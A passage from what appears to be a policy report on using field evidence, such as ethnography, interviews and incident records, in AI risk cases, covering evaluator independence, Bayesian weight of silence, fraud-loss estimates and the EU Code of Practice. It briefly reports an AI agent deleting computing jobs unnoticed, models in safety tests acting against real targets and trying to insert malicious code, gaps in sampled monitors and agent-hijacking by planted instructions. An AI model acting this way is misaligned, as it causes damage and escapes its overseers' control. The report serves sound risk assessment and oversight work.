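Publication rules further limit this kind of evidence. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rules for Apollo, which can't publish anything it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This makes some sense, since one employee's remark may be wrong. But ethnographers learn most from the difference between the official account and what people do, and this rule lets the company decide whether to confirm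 its employees' account. Apollo's best protection is that it can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it isn't allowed to publish results about such models. Its public report will therefore not cover the stage when a model is used only internally, which is when having evaluators inside the company is most useful. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which has authority over the company, will get the full report and can act on it, but outsiders won't know what it contains.

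### Whether a guest can stay independent

An evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it does accept access and free use of models, and it could not have done the November assessment without them. METR warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

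Personal ties can also affect an observer's judgment. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Observers who share an office with their hosts for months also tend to befriend them and see problems as they do. Ethnographers have long worried about this and often leave the site for a while, or discuss their notes with someone who has never been there.

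Anthropic likens resident evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is useful, but an examiner has legal powers, and a bank can't end the inspection. Examiners report, mostly confidentially, to an authority that can order changes. METR can speak publicly within limits but can't compel Anthropic to do anything. A legal right of access would reduce an evaluator's dependence on the company more than any clause in a voluntary agreement.

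METR's record so far suggests that evaluators can be frank about a company that gives them access. It criticised the February survey, questioned the August report's claim about the threshold, and opened its November assessment with the redactions. But the public sees reports only from evaluators that companies agreed to let in. OpenAI, for example, has to approve each member of Transluce's team. If companies prefer gentle evaluators, the published reports could all be honest and still be too favourable as a group.

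A finding that embarrasses the host deserves more trust than one that pleases it, because the observer had a reason to soften the embarrassing finding. This test is harder to apply to the claim that Anthropic's progress had doubled, which is alarming for safety but also makes the company look technically strong while it is preparing to sell shares. The test applies more clearly to METR's remarks on how Anthropic reported its own estimate.

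Several of the current terms would improve any study of an institution. Transluce will report what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. Without that record, a reader can't tell whether Transluce found nothing or was not allowed to look. Transluce can also take disputes to a board committee instead of relying on the managers it is assessing. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's principles for assessors is that a company should have time to fix problems before publication. This is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit but makes less sense for a finding about how people work, and any delay should have a fixed limit.

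### What one site can support

One site is enough to disprove a claim that something never happens. If a company claims in its risk case that its monitors catch every dangerous action by its AI agents, one verified failure refutes the claim. METR and Redwood Research, in a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's own agents. OpenAI reports that it has since fixed those that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this.

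A study of a single site can also reveal a mechanism that nobody had thought to measure, like the barcodes on the doorframes, but it can't show how common the mechanism is. Ranganathan and Ye's finding may hold at most technology companies, or only at those where staff are keen on AI and can choose their own tasks. METR's figure applies to Anthropic, and a company with different models and less computing power could have a very different one.

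Studying more sites helps most when researchers choose sites that differ in the suspected cause of the effect. If AI expands work because people can pick their own tasks, the effect should be smaller in a call centre, where software assigns the next call. A second study there would reveal more than another study at a technology company. Researchers can make a similar comparison more cheaply between departments of one organisation, as the radiology study did.

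Ethnographers can also tell other researchers what to count. Suppose an ethnographer finds that caseworkers in one office open an AI summary and approve it within five seconds whenever the queue is long. The agency can then search the logs of all 200 of its offices for approvals that fast and check whether clients appeal those decisions more often. The agency would not have known from the logs alone that a five-second approval could be a sign of a rushed review, because an expert could also approve a simple case that quickly.

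## Combining the evidence in a risk case

A risk case has to combine findings from very different studies into one argument. A common mistake is to cite a method for a claim it can't test. For example, a trial with student volunteers is no evidence that a fraud ring will adopt the tool. In the table below, a method can "carry" a claim if a careful reader could accept the claim on that evidence alone, and can only "support" it if the evidence makes the claim more believable but leaves an obvious alternative explanation.

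| Claim | Method that can carry it | Method that can only support it | Most common wrong inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent: someone wants to cause this harm | Offender interviews checked against police or court files | Forum posts and chat logs | Anyone who asks a dangerous question means harm |
| Adoption: those people use AI regularly | Insider interviews and account records that agree | Forum posts and advertisements for tools | People who talk about a tool use it |
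| Added success: AI raises their chance of succeeding | A randomised trial or field experiment with similar people and tasks | Benchmarks and users' own estimates | No significant difference means no effect |
| Size of harm: how much damage each success does | Bank, court or health records that follow victims | Complaints to police and offenders' boasts | Every loss that involves AI is a loss that AI caused |
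| Defence: how much harm other people prevent | Observation of the checks, plus outcomes before and after the checks change | Written procedures and override rates | A reviewer catches errors because the rules require a review |
| Change over time: the harm is growing or shrinking | The same measurement repeated on random samples | Counts of posts, bans or incident reports | More detected cases mean more cases |

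Intent is often the hardest claim to establish, because an AI company's records show what people asked for but rarely why. In 30 days of activity, Anthropic found about 35 separate biology research efforts that looked concerning, according to KEYT, a Californian news station. The company could not tell whether the people meant harm or were doing legitimate science. Some users had bypassed regional blocks, but a scientist in a blocked country might do that just to use the product. The 35 efforts are reasonable evidence that trained people use the model for sensitive work, but a risk case should not count them as 35 potential attackers.

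When no one intends harm, the author can replace the claim about intent with one about how an institution uses the tool. Observation inside the institution can support that claim, and the other rows still apply.

### A fraud case in dollars

Suppose a regulator wants to know how much a model adds to one kind of fraud, in which each success costs the victim $10,000. Before AI, offenders made 10,000 attempts a year and 2 percent succeeded, so victims lost

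10,000 × 0.02 × $10,000 = $2 million

One analyst relies on laboratory results. Volunteers with AI succeeded twice as often as those without it, and a speed test suggested that a fraudster with AI could make twice as many attempts. The analyst assumes that every offender will use the model. Victims then lose

20,000 × 0.04 × $10,000 = $8 million

which is $6 million more than before.

A second analyst waits until the model has been in use for some months and collects field evidence. Bank customers' diaries suggest that attempts have risen only to 12,000, perhaps because the gangs are short of accounts to receive the money. Interviews and account records suggest that half of the attempts involve AI. Leaked conversations put the success rate at 3 percent for those attempts and still 2 percent for the rest. Victims lose

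12,000 × (0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.02) × $10,000 = $3 million

which is $1 million more than before.

The laboratory trial may have been sound, since most of the gap between $6 million and $1 million comes from quantities it didn't measure. To see which assumption matters most, the regulator can put the laboratory-based values into the second estimate one at a time. Raising the number of attempts to 20,000 increases the added losses from $1 million to $3 million. Assuming everyone uses AI increases them only to $1.6 million, and so does assuming a 4 percent success rate. The regulator should therefore pay for a better count of attempts before paying for a larger trial.

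The field-based inputs are uncertain too. If the evidence fits 10,000 to 15,000 attempts, with AI used in 30 to 70 percent of them, the added losses could range from $0.3 million to about $2 million. A risk case should give this range rather than only the $1 million estimate.

Defences can hide the effect of AI. Suppose banks begin to delay suspicious transfers, and this stops a third of the frauds that would otherwise have succeeded. In the field-based case, losses fall from $3 million back to $2 million. Without AI, the same delays would have reduced losses to about $1.3 million, so AI is still adding roughly $0.7 million a year, though a journalist might conclude from the return to $2 million that it has made no difference.

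### How much silence should change an estimate

Risk cases often rely on nobody having seen the harm happen. Under Bayes' rule, the weight of this evidence depends on how likely we would be to see no harm if the case's claim were true, compared with if it were false.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 30 percent belief that a model gives offenders real uplift in some crime. A search of criminal forums finds no sign of it. If the uplift were real, some users would probably mention it, so the analyst puts the chance of silence at 60 percent. If it were not real, the chance of silence would be 95 percent, which leaves 5 percent for false boasts. The analyst's belief falls to

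(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 21%

If people who succeed with AI seldom post about it, the chance of finding no posts when the uplift is real might be 90 percent instead of 60. The estimated probability that the uplift is real then falls only to 29 percent, so the search provides almost no evidence against it.

Researchers cannot tell from the forums whether 60 or 90 percent is closer to the truth. They could estimate the figure from court files by checking how many people convicted of crimes in which they used AI had mentioned it on a forum beforehand. Offenders who get caught may be more talkative than the rest, so the estimate would probably overstate how informative silence is.

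A credible post would change the analyst's belief much more than silence does. With the first set of numbers, finding one raises the estimate from 30 percent to 77 percent. If successful users seldom post, the estimate rises only to 46 percent, because a larger share of posts would be false boasts.

Searching a second forum and again finding nothing would reduce the 21 percent to 15 percent only if the two results were independent. If members of both forums keep quiet because they fear the police, the second search adds very little evidence.

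A lack of alarms is not evidence of safety if nobody could have detected the harm. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's outside contractors, who rate and test its models, used them without the filters that block dangerous biology. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the company from recording what they would have flagged. This involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). No alarms would have been recorded in those months whether or not anyone misused the models, so their absence should not have changed anyone's estimate of misuse.

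Anthropic recovered some of the lost evidence because it had kept transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an AI model later flagged 1,197 of them as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This finding counts as evidence because it comes from an actual check, though someone who split a project into innocent-looking questions might have gone unnoticed.

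A monitor that checks a small sample of traffic has a similar weakness. According to the commentary, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise one of its risk ratings all occurred in a category of traffic that its monitor sampled at a rate of only 0.2 percent. If the monitor picks requests independently, an incident of 100 requests has an 82 percent chance (0.998¹⁰⁰) of never appearing in the sample. In another incident, an AI agent deleted many computing jobs. Staff found out from the damage, because automated monitoring covered neither the agent nor the employee who had started it.

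A lack of reported harm is stronger evidence when the harm would be hard to hide. Anthropic's August report considers whether someone could take control of its AI agents by planting instructions in material they read, then use them for work on biological weapons. The company argues that anyone with a reliable way to do this could already make money by stealing computing power for ordinary jobs, and that no large operation doing so seems to exist. This is a good argument against the existence of a cheap and reliable way to hijack agents, but a weaker one against the threat of a single careful attacker who needs the method to work only a few times.

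### Evidence that arrives after the harm

The main objection to relying on field evidence is that researchers can collect it only once people are using a model, when some may already have suffered harm. For an engineered disease, field evidence of harm might not exist until there is an outbreak. The evidence may also describe a model that offenders have since replaced. In Anthropic's latest collection of misuse cases, published in September 2026, all but one involved models less capable than the company's strongest class.

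This is a strong objection to requiring field evidence before acting, but a weaker objection to using it afterwards to decide whether to keep, strengthen or remove a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard in the fraud example would prevent all of the added losses but cost honest users $2 million a year in blocked requests and delays. If the laboratory-based estimate is right, waiting six months for field evidence would add $3 million in fraud losses and save honest users $1 million, a net loss of $2 million. If the field-based estimate is right, having the safeguard in place for those six months would produce a net loss of $0.5 million. On these numbers, the company should introduce the safeguard first and do the research later, unless it thinks the laboratory-based estimate has less than a 20 percent chance of being right.

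Safeguards make harm harder to study because they change what researchers can observe. If fraud stays low after a company introduces a safeguard, the safeguard may be working, or offenders may never have wanted the tool. The company could find out by relaxing the safeguard for a random group of established customers, or by studying a similar model that lacks it. Neither method would be acceptable for a safeguard that blocks help with weapons.

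Field evidence can lower a risk estimate if the method would probably have detected the harm, the study covers the kind of people in the threat model, and those people have had the AI model long enough to adopt it. Studies of common frauds can meet these conditions because there are many attempts and banks can count the losses. Fraudsters also keep trying, so an analyst who lowers the estimate too far will find out within months.

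For rare attacks with many victims, field evidence should in practice only raise an estimate. Suppose the chance of such an attack is 2 percent a year without uplift and 4 percent with it, and an analyst again starts with a 30 percent belief that the uplift is real. One year without an attack barely changes that belief, and ten such years lower it only to 26 percent. An attack in the first year would raise it to 46 percent.

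In July 2026 the AI Security Institute tested several models with live internet access and without their normal safeguards. In ten of 122 runs of one challenge, a model took action against real targets. In the most serious case, it tried to slip malicious code into other people's software. In response, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", although it thought its formal arguments probably still supported the lower rating. This was a sensible precaution, because the incident suggested that those arguments might be missing something.

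A capability test should be enough to trigger safeguards when the harm would be severe and irreversible, or when the company can't withdraw the model because anyone can download it. Anthropic followed this rule when it released Claude Opus 4. Its tests could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons capable of mass casualties, so the company applied stricter protections without waiting for proof that the model would help or evidence that anyone wanted to use it this way.

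If a capability test can trigger safeguards by itself, its negative results must also be trustworthy. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic's conclusion about new chemical and biological weapons depended mostly on tests that may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Even if three experts all find a model unhelpful, that is weak evidence about what a fourth would find. If a company cannot recruit more experts, it should treat the result as uncertain and keep the safeguards.

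Researchers can also shorten the delay. Luca Righetti suggests in his post for METR that an uplift trial could run continuously if decision-makers need constant evidence, with new participants joining as new models come out. This would need permanent staff and funding, which most research grants don't provide.

Field research can also show a safeguard's downsides. If a filter keeps blocking a biologist's harmless questions, the biologist may give up or switch to a model with no filter. A diary study of legitimate scientists could measure this within weeks without putting anyone at risk.

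### When a finding expires

For each finding in a risk case, the author should list the model it describes, the dates when researchers collected the data, and the event after which the author will stop relying on the finding. Otherwise a result about an old model can stay in the case long after it stops being informative.

Findings that AI did not help should expire fastest. If a model gave volunteers no significant benefit, the result should lapse as soon as a new model does clearly better at the steps where the volunteers went wrong. By this rule, the Active Site result should be replaced, because newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. Findings that AI did help last longer, because a stronger model will probably help at least as much unless it has better safeguards. The old result can therefore serve as a minimum estimate of how much the newer model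 helps.

Evidence on offenders' adoption of AI depends less on test scores. It should be treated as out of date when something changes their reasons to use AI, such as a large fall in price, an agent that can run a whole scam, or a police raid that makes human workers scarce.

Findings about how people behave at work can stay valid for years, even as the software improves. For example, damaged wristbands led nurses to scan copied barcodes, and a smarter drug-checking program would not have repaired the wristbands. A finding like this should be used only until the hospital changes the procedure or the equipment.

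An expired finding still has some value. In the fraud example, when a more persuasive model comes out, the analyst could replace the 3 percent success rate with a range of 3 to 5 percent, then narrow the range once new data arrive. If the conclusion of the case holds across the wider range, the new model doesn't yet require a new study. Otherwise, the analyst knows that the first study to commission is one that measures the success rate again.

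According to an outside summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, Anthropic has to publish a discussion of how a new model affects its risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. The full reports appear every three to six months (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). A fixed schedule alone would be too slow when several models can come out between two reports. But short deadlines can lower quality. Anthropic (2026) explains in its policy's version history that in 2024 it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed testing.

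### What the EU Code requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers several of the methods in this report. Companies can voluntarily use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission notes that the code's chapter on safety and security concerns only providers of the most advanced models. In a statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they had about 5 to 15 companies in mind.

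As part of analysing each major risk, companies that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commit to gathering information that does not depend on tests of the model. The Code's examples include expert interviews, records of past incidents, and interviews, surveys and community consultations with ordinary people about how models affect them. The Code also mentions vulnerable groups and participatory research, in which the people affected take part in the study.

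The most useful provision in this part requires companies to use this information when they design their model tests. If former scam workers report that they mainly used AI to translate messages and adjust their tone, a company should test those skills as well as malware writing. But the methods listed for gathering information are only examples, and each company chooses what is appropriate for the risk, so a company could rely on web searches and a panel of experts without interviewing any users.

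After release, companies have to monitor what happens. They again choose from a list of examples, which includes user feedback, regular contact with affected groups, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, support for outside scientific research, and monitoring of public forums and known malware. To find serious incidents, companies commit to reviewing other sources, such as police and media reports, research papers and incident databases. Their incident reports should also cover patterns of near misses that may be related.

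If a company learns that its model was involved in someone's death, it has ten days to send an initial report. This deadline helps only if the company finds out, so coroners and hospitals would have to report suspected cases for the rule to work well.

Companies also commit to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models for monitoring after release. This access includes the models' written reasoning, where available, but not users' conversations. The evaluators therefore could not use it to check the error rates behind a company's estimate of how many users are in distress.

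The Code gives field evidence a smaller role in the final decision. Companies normally judge whether a risk is acceptable using levels defined by what the model can do, and estimates of actual risk are optional. Relying on capability levels is reasonable for biological weapons, where field evidence comes too late. It works less well for a harm like fraud, since a model with modest abilities could cause large losses if enough criminals adopt it.

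Field evidence could have more influence through the safety margin, the allowance for error that companies must build into this decision. The margin has to account for the limits of the assessment, and the Code gives the past accuracy of similar assessments as an example. A company could compare the misuse it predicted for its last three models with what researchers later found, then widen the margin if it had underestimated the misuse. In the Singapore Consensus, Song and colleagues call for better quantitative methods, partly so that companies won't need such large margins.

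The Code also requires a company to state, before release, the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. The company must update its report if one of those conditions occurs, if people start using the model in materially different ways, or if new developments seriously undermine the external validity of its tests. It must also update reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model whose capabilities and behaviour haven't changed. These rules would be more useful if companies stated the conditions in measurable terms. For example, a company could state that its reasoning fails if more than a quarter of newly interviewed scam workers report using agents to run entire conversations.

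### How companies and risk models use field data

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires Risk Reports that cover all its deployed models. The company says it will publish these reports with some redactions and aims to have independent outsiders review them. The measures against chemical and biological weapons in the February 2026 report's contents list include threat intelligence, monitoring and a reward scheme for people who find flaws.

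Most of the field data in the August report comes from incidents and the company's own monitoring, which reveal failures better than they reveal intent or adoption. The February report also used a staff survey as evidence, which METR (2026) criticised.

The August report formally rates four threat models but does not rate cyberattacks. Yet according to the commentary, cyber incidents drove more of the changes in the report than anything else. The company therefore has some of its richest field data on a risk it doesn't publicly rate, so readers can't see how new evidence changes its view of that risk. A formal estimate of cyber risk would be a good place to start combining field data with capability tests.

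Quantitative risk models include more of the steps between an attacker and the resulting damage. Murray and colleagues built a baseline without AI for each of their nine models of cyberattacks, using threat intelligence, past cases and review by an expert. They then estimated how the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage would change if an AI system reached certain scores on two hacking benchmarks. In seven of the nine models, the estimates implied that the AI systems of the time already increased the total risk.

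Murray and colleagues therefore draw the baseline partly from field data, but estimate the effect of AI from judgements about benchmark scores. They can estimate the risk from a new system as soon as someone has tested it, which partly answers the objection about timing. The method stops working when a system can do every task in the benchmark, because a better system then gets the same score and the same estimate of risk.

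Murray and colleagues used language models as simulated experts. The models gave probability estimates similar to those of human experts, but often predicted much smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers. Simulated experts are therefore a poor substitute for field research on those quantities. The models were also more confident than the human experts, which could make a risk case look more precise than it is.

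Researchers can add field data to such a model without rebuilding it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes how modellers represent an expert's probability estimate as a beta distribution, a curve showing how likely each value between 0 and 1 is. A computer then draws thousands of values from these curves and combines them to produce a range for the total risk.

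A beta distribution is easy to update with observed cases. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of AI-assisted fraud at 4 percent, with as much confidence as if they had watched 100 attempts and seen 4 succeed. Researchers then obtain records of 300 real attempts, of which 6 succeeded. The new estimate is

(4 + 6) / (100 + 300) = 2.5%

The records count three times as much as the expert's judgment because there are three times as many cases. This weighting is right only if the 300 attempts are typical. If they all came from one badly run compound, the analyst should give them less weight, for example by counting them as 50 attempts with one success, which would make the estimate 3.3 percent.

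Data on real attacks are becoming easier to use in this way. Guru and colleagues used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, to classify the activity of accounts that Anthropic had banned, and Verizon included some of the results in its 2026 report on data breaches. Murray and colleagues used the same catalogue to divide their attacks into steps. A modeller could therefore check whether attackers use AI at the steps where the models predict it helps most, such as getting into a network, although the banned accounts can't show how many attackers do so.

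Risk models and safety cases have mostly developed separately. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) finds that most structured work on AI scenarios has gone into safety cases. Its examples include a template for arguing that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. While that argument holds, a company hardly needs to know what attackers want or which tools they use. Once a model does too well on capability tests to support that argument, the company has to argue from its safeguards or from how people behave, so field evidence becomes more important as models improve.

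*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) treats safety cases and risk models as complementary, because a safety case can cite a risk model's results. A safety case that does this should show where each of the model's inputs came from. A reader who knows that the success rate comes from a trial, the adoption rate from 34 interviews and the number of attackers from a guess can replace the guess with their own and see whether the conclusion changes.
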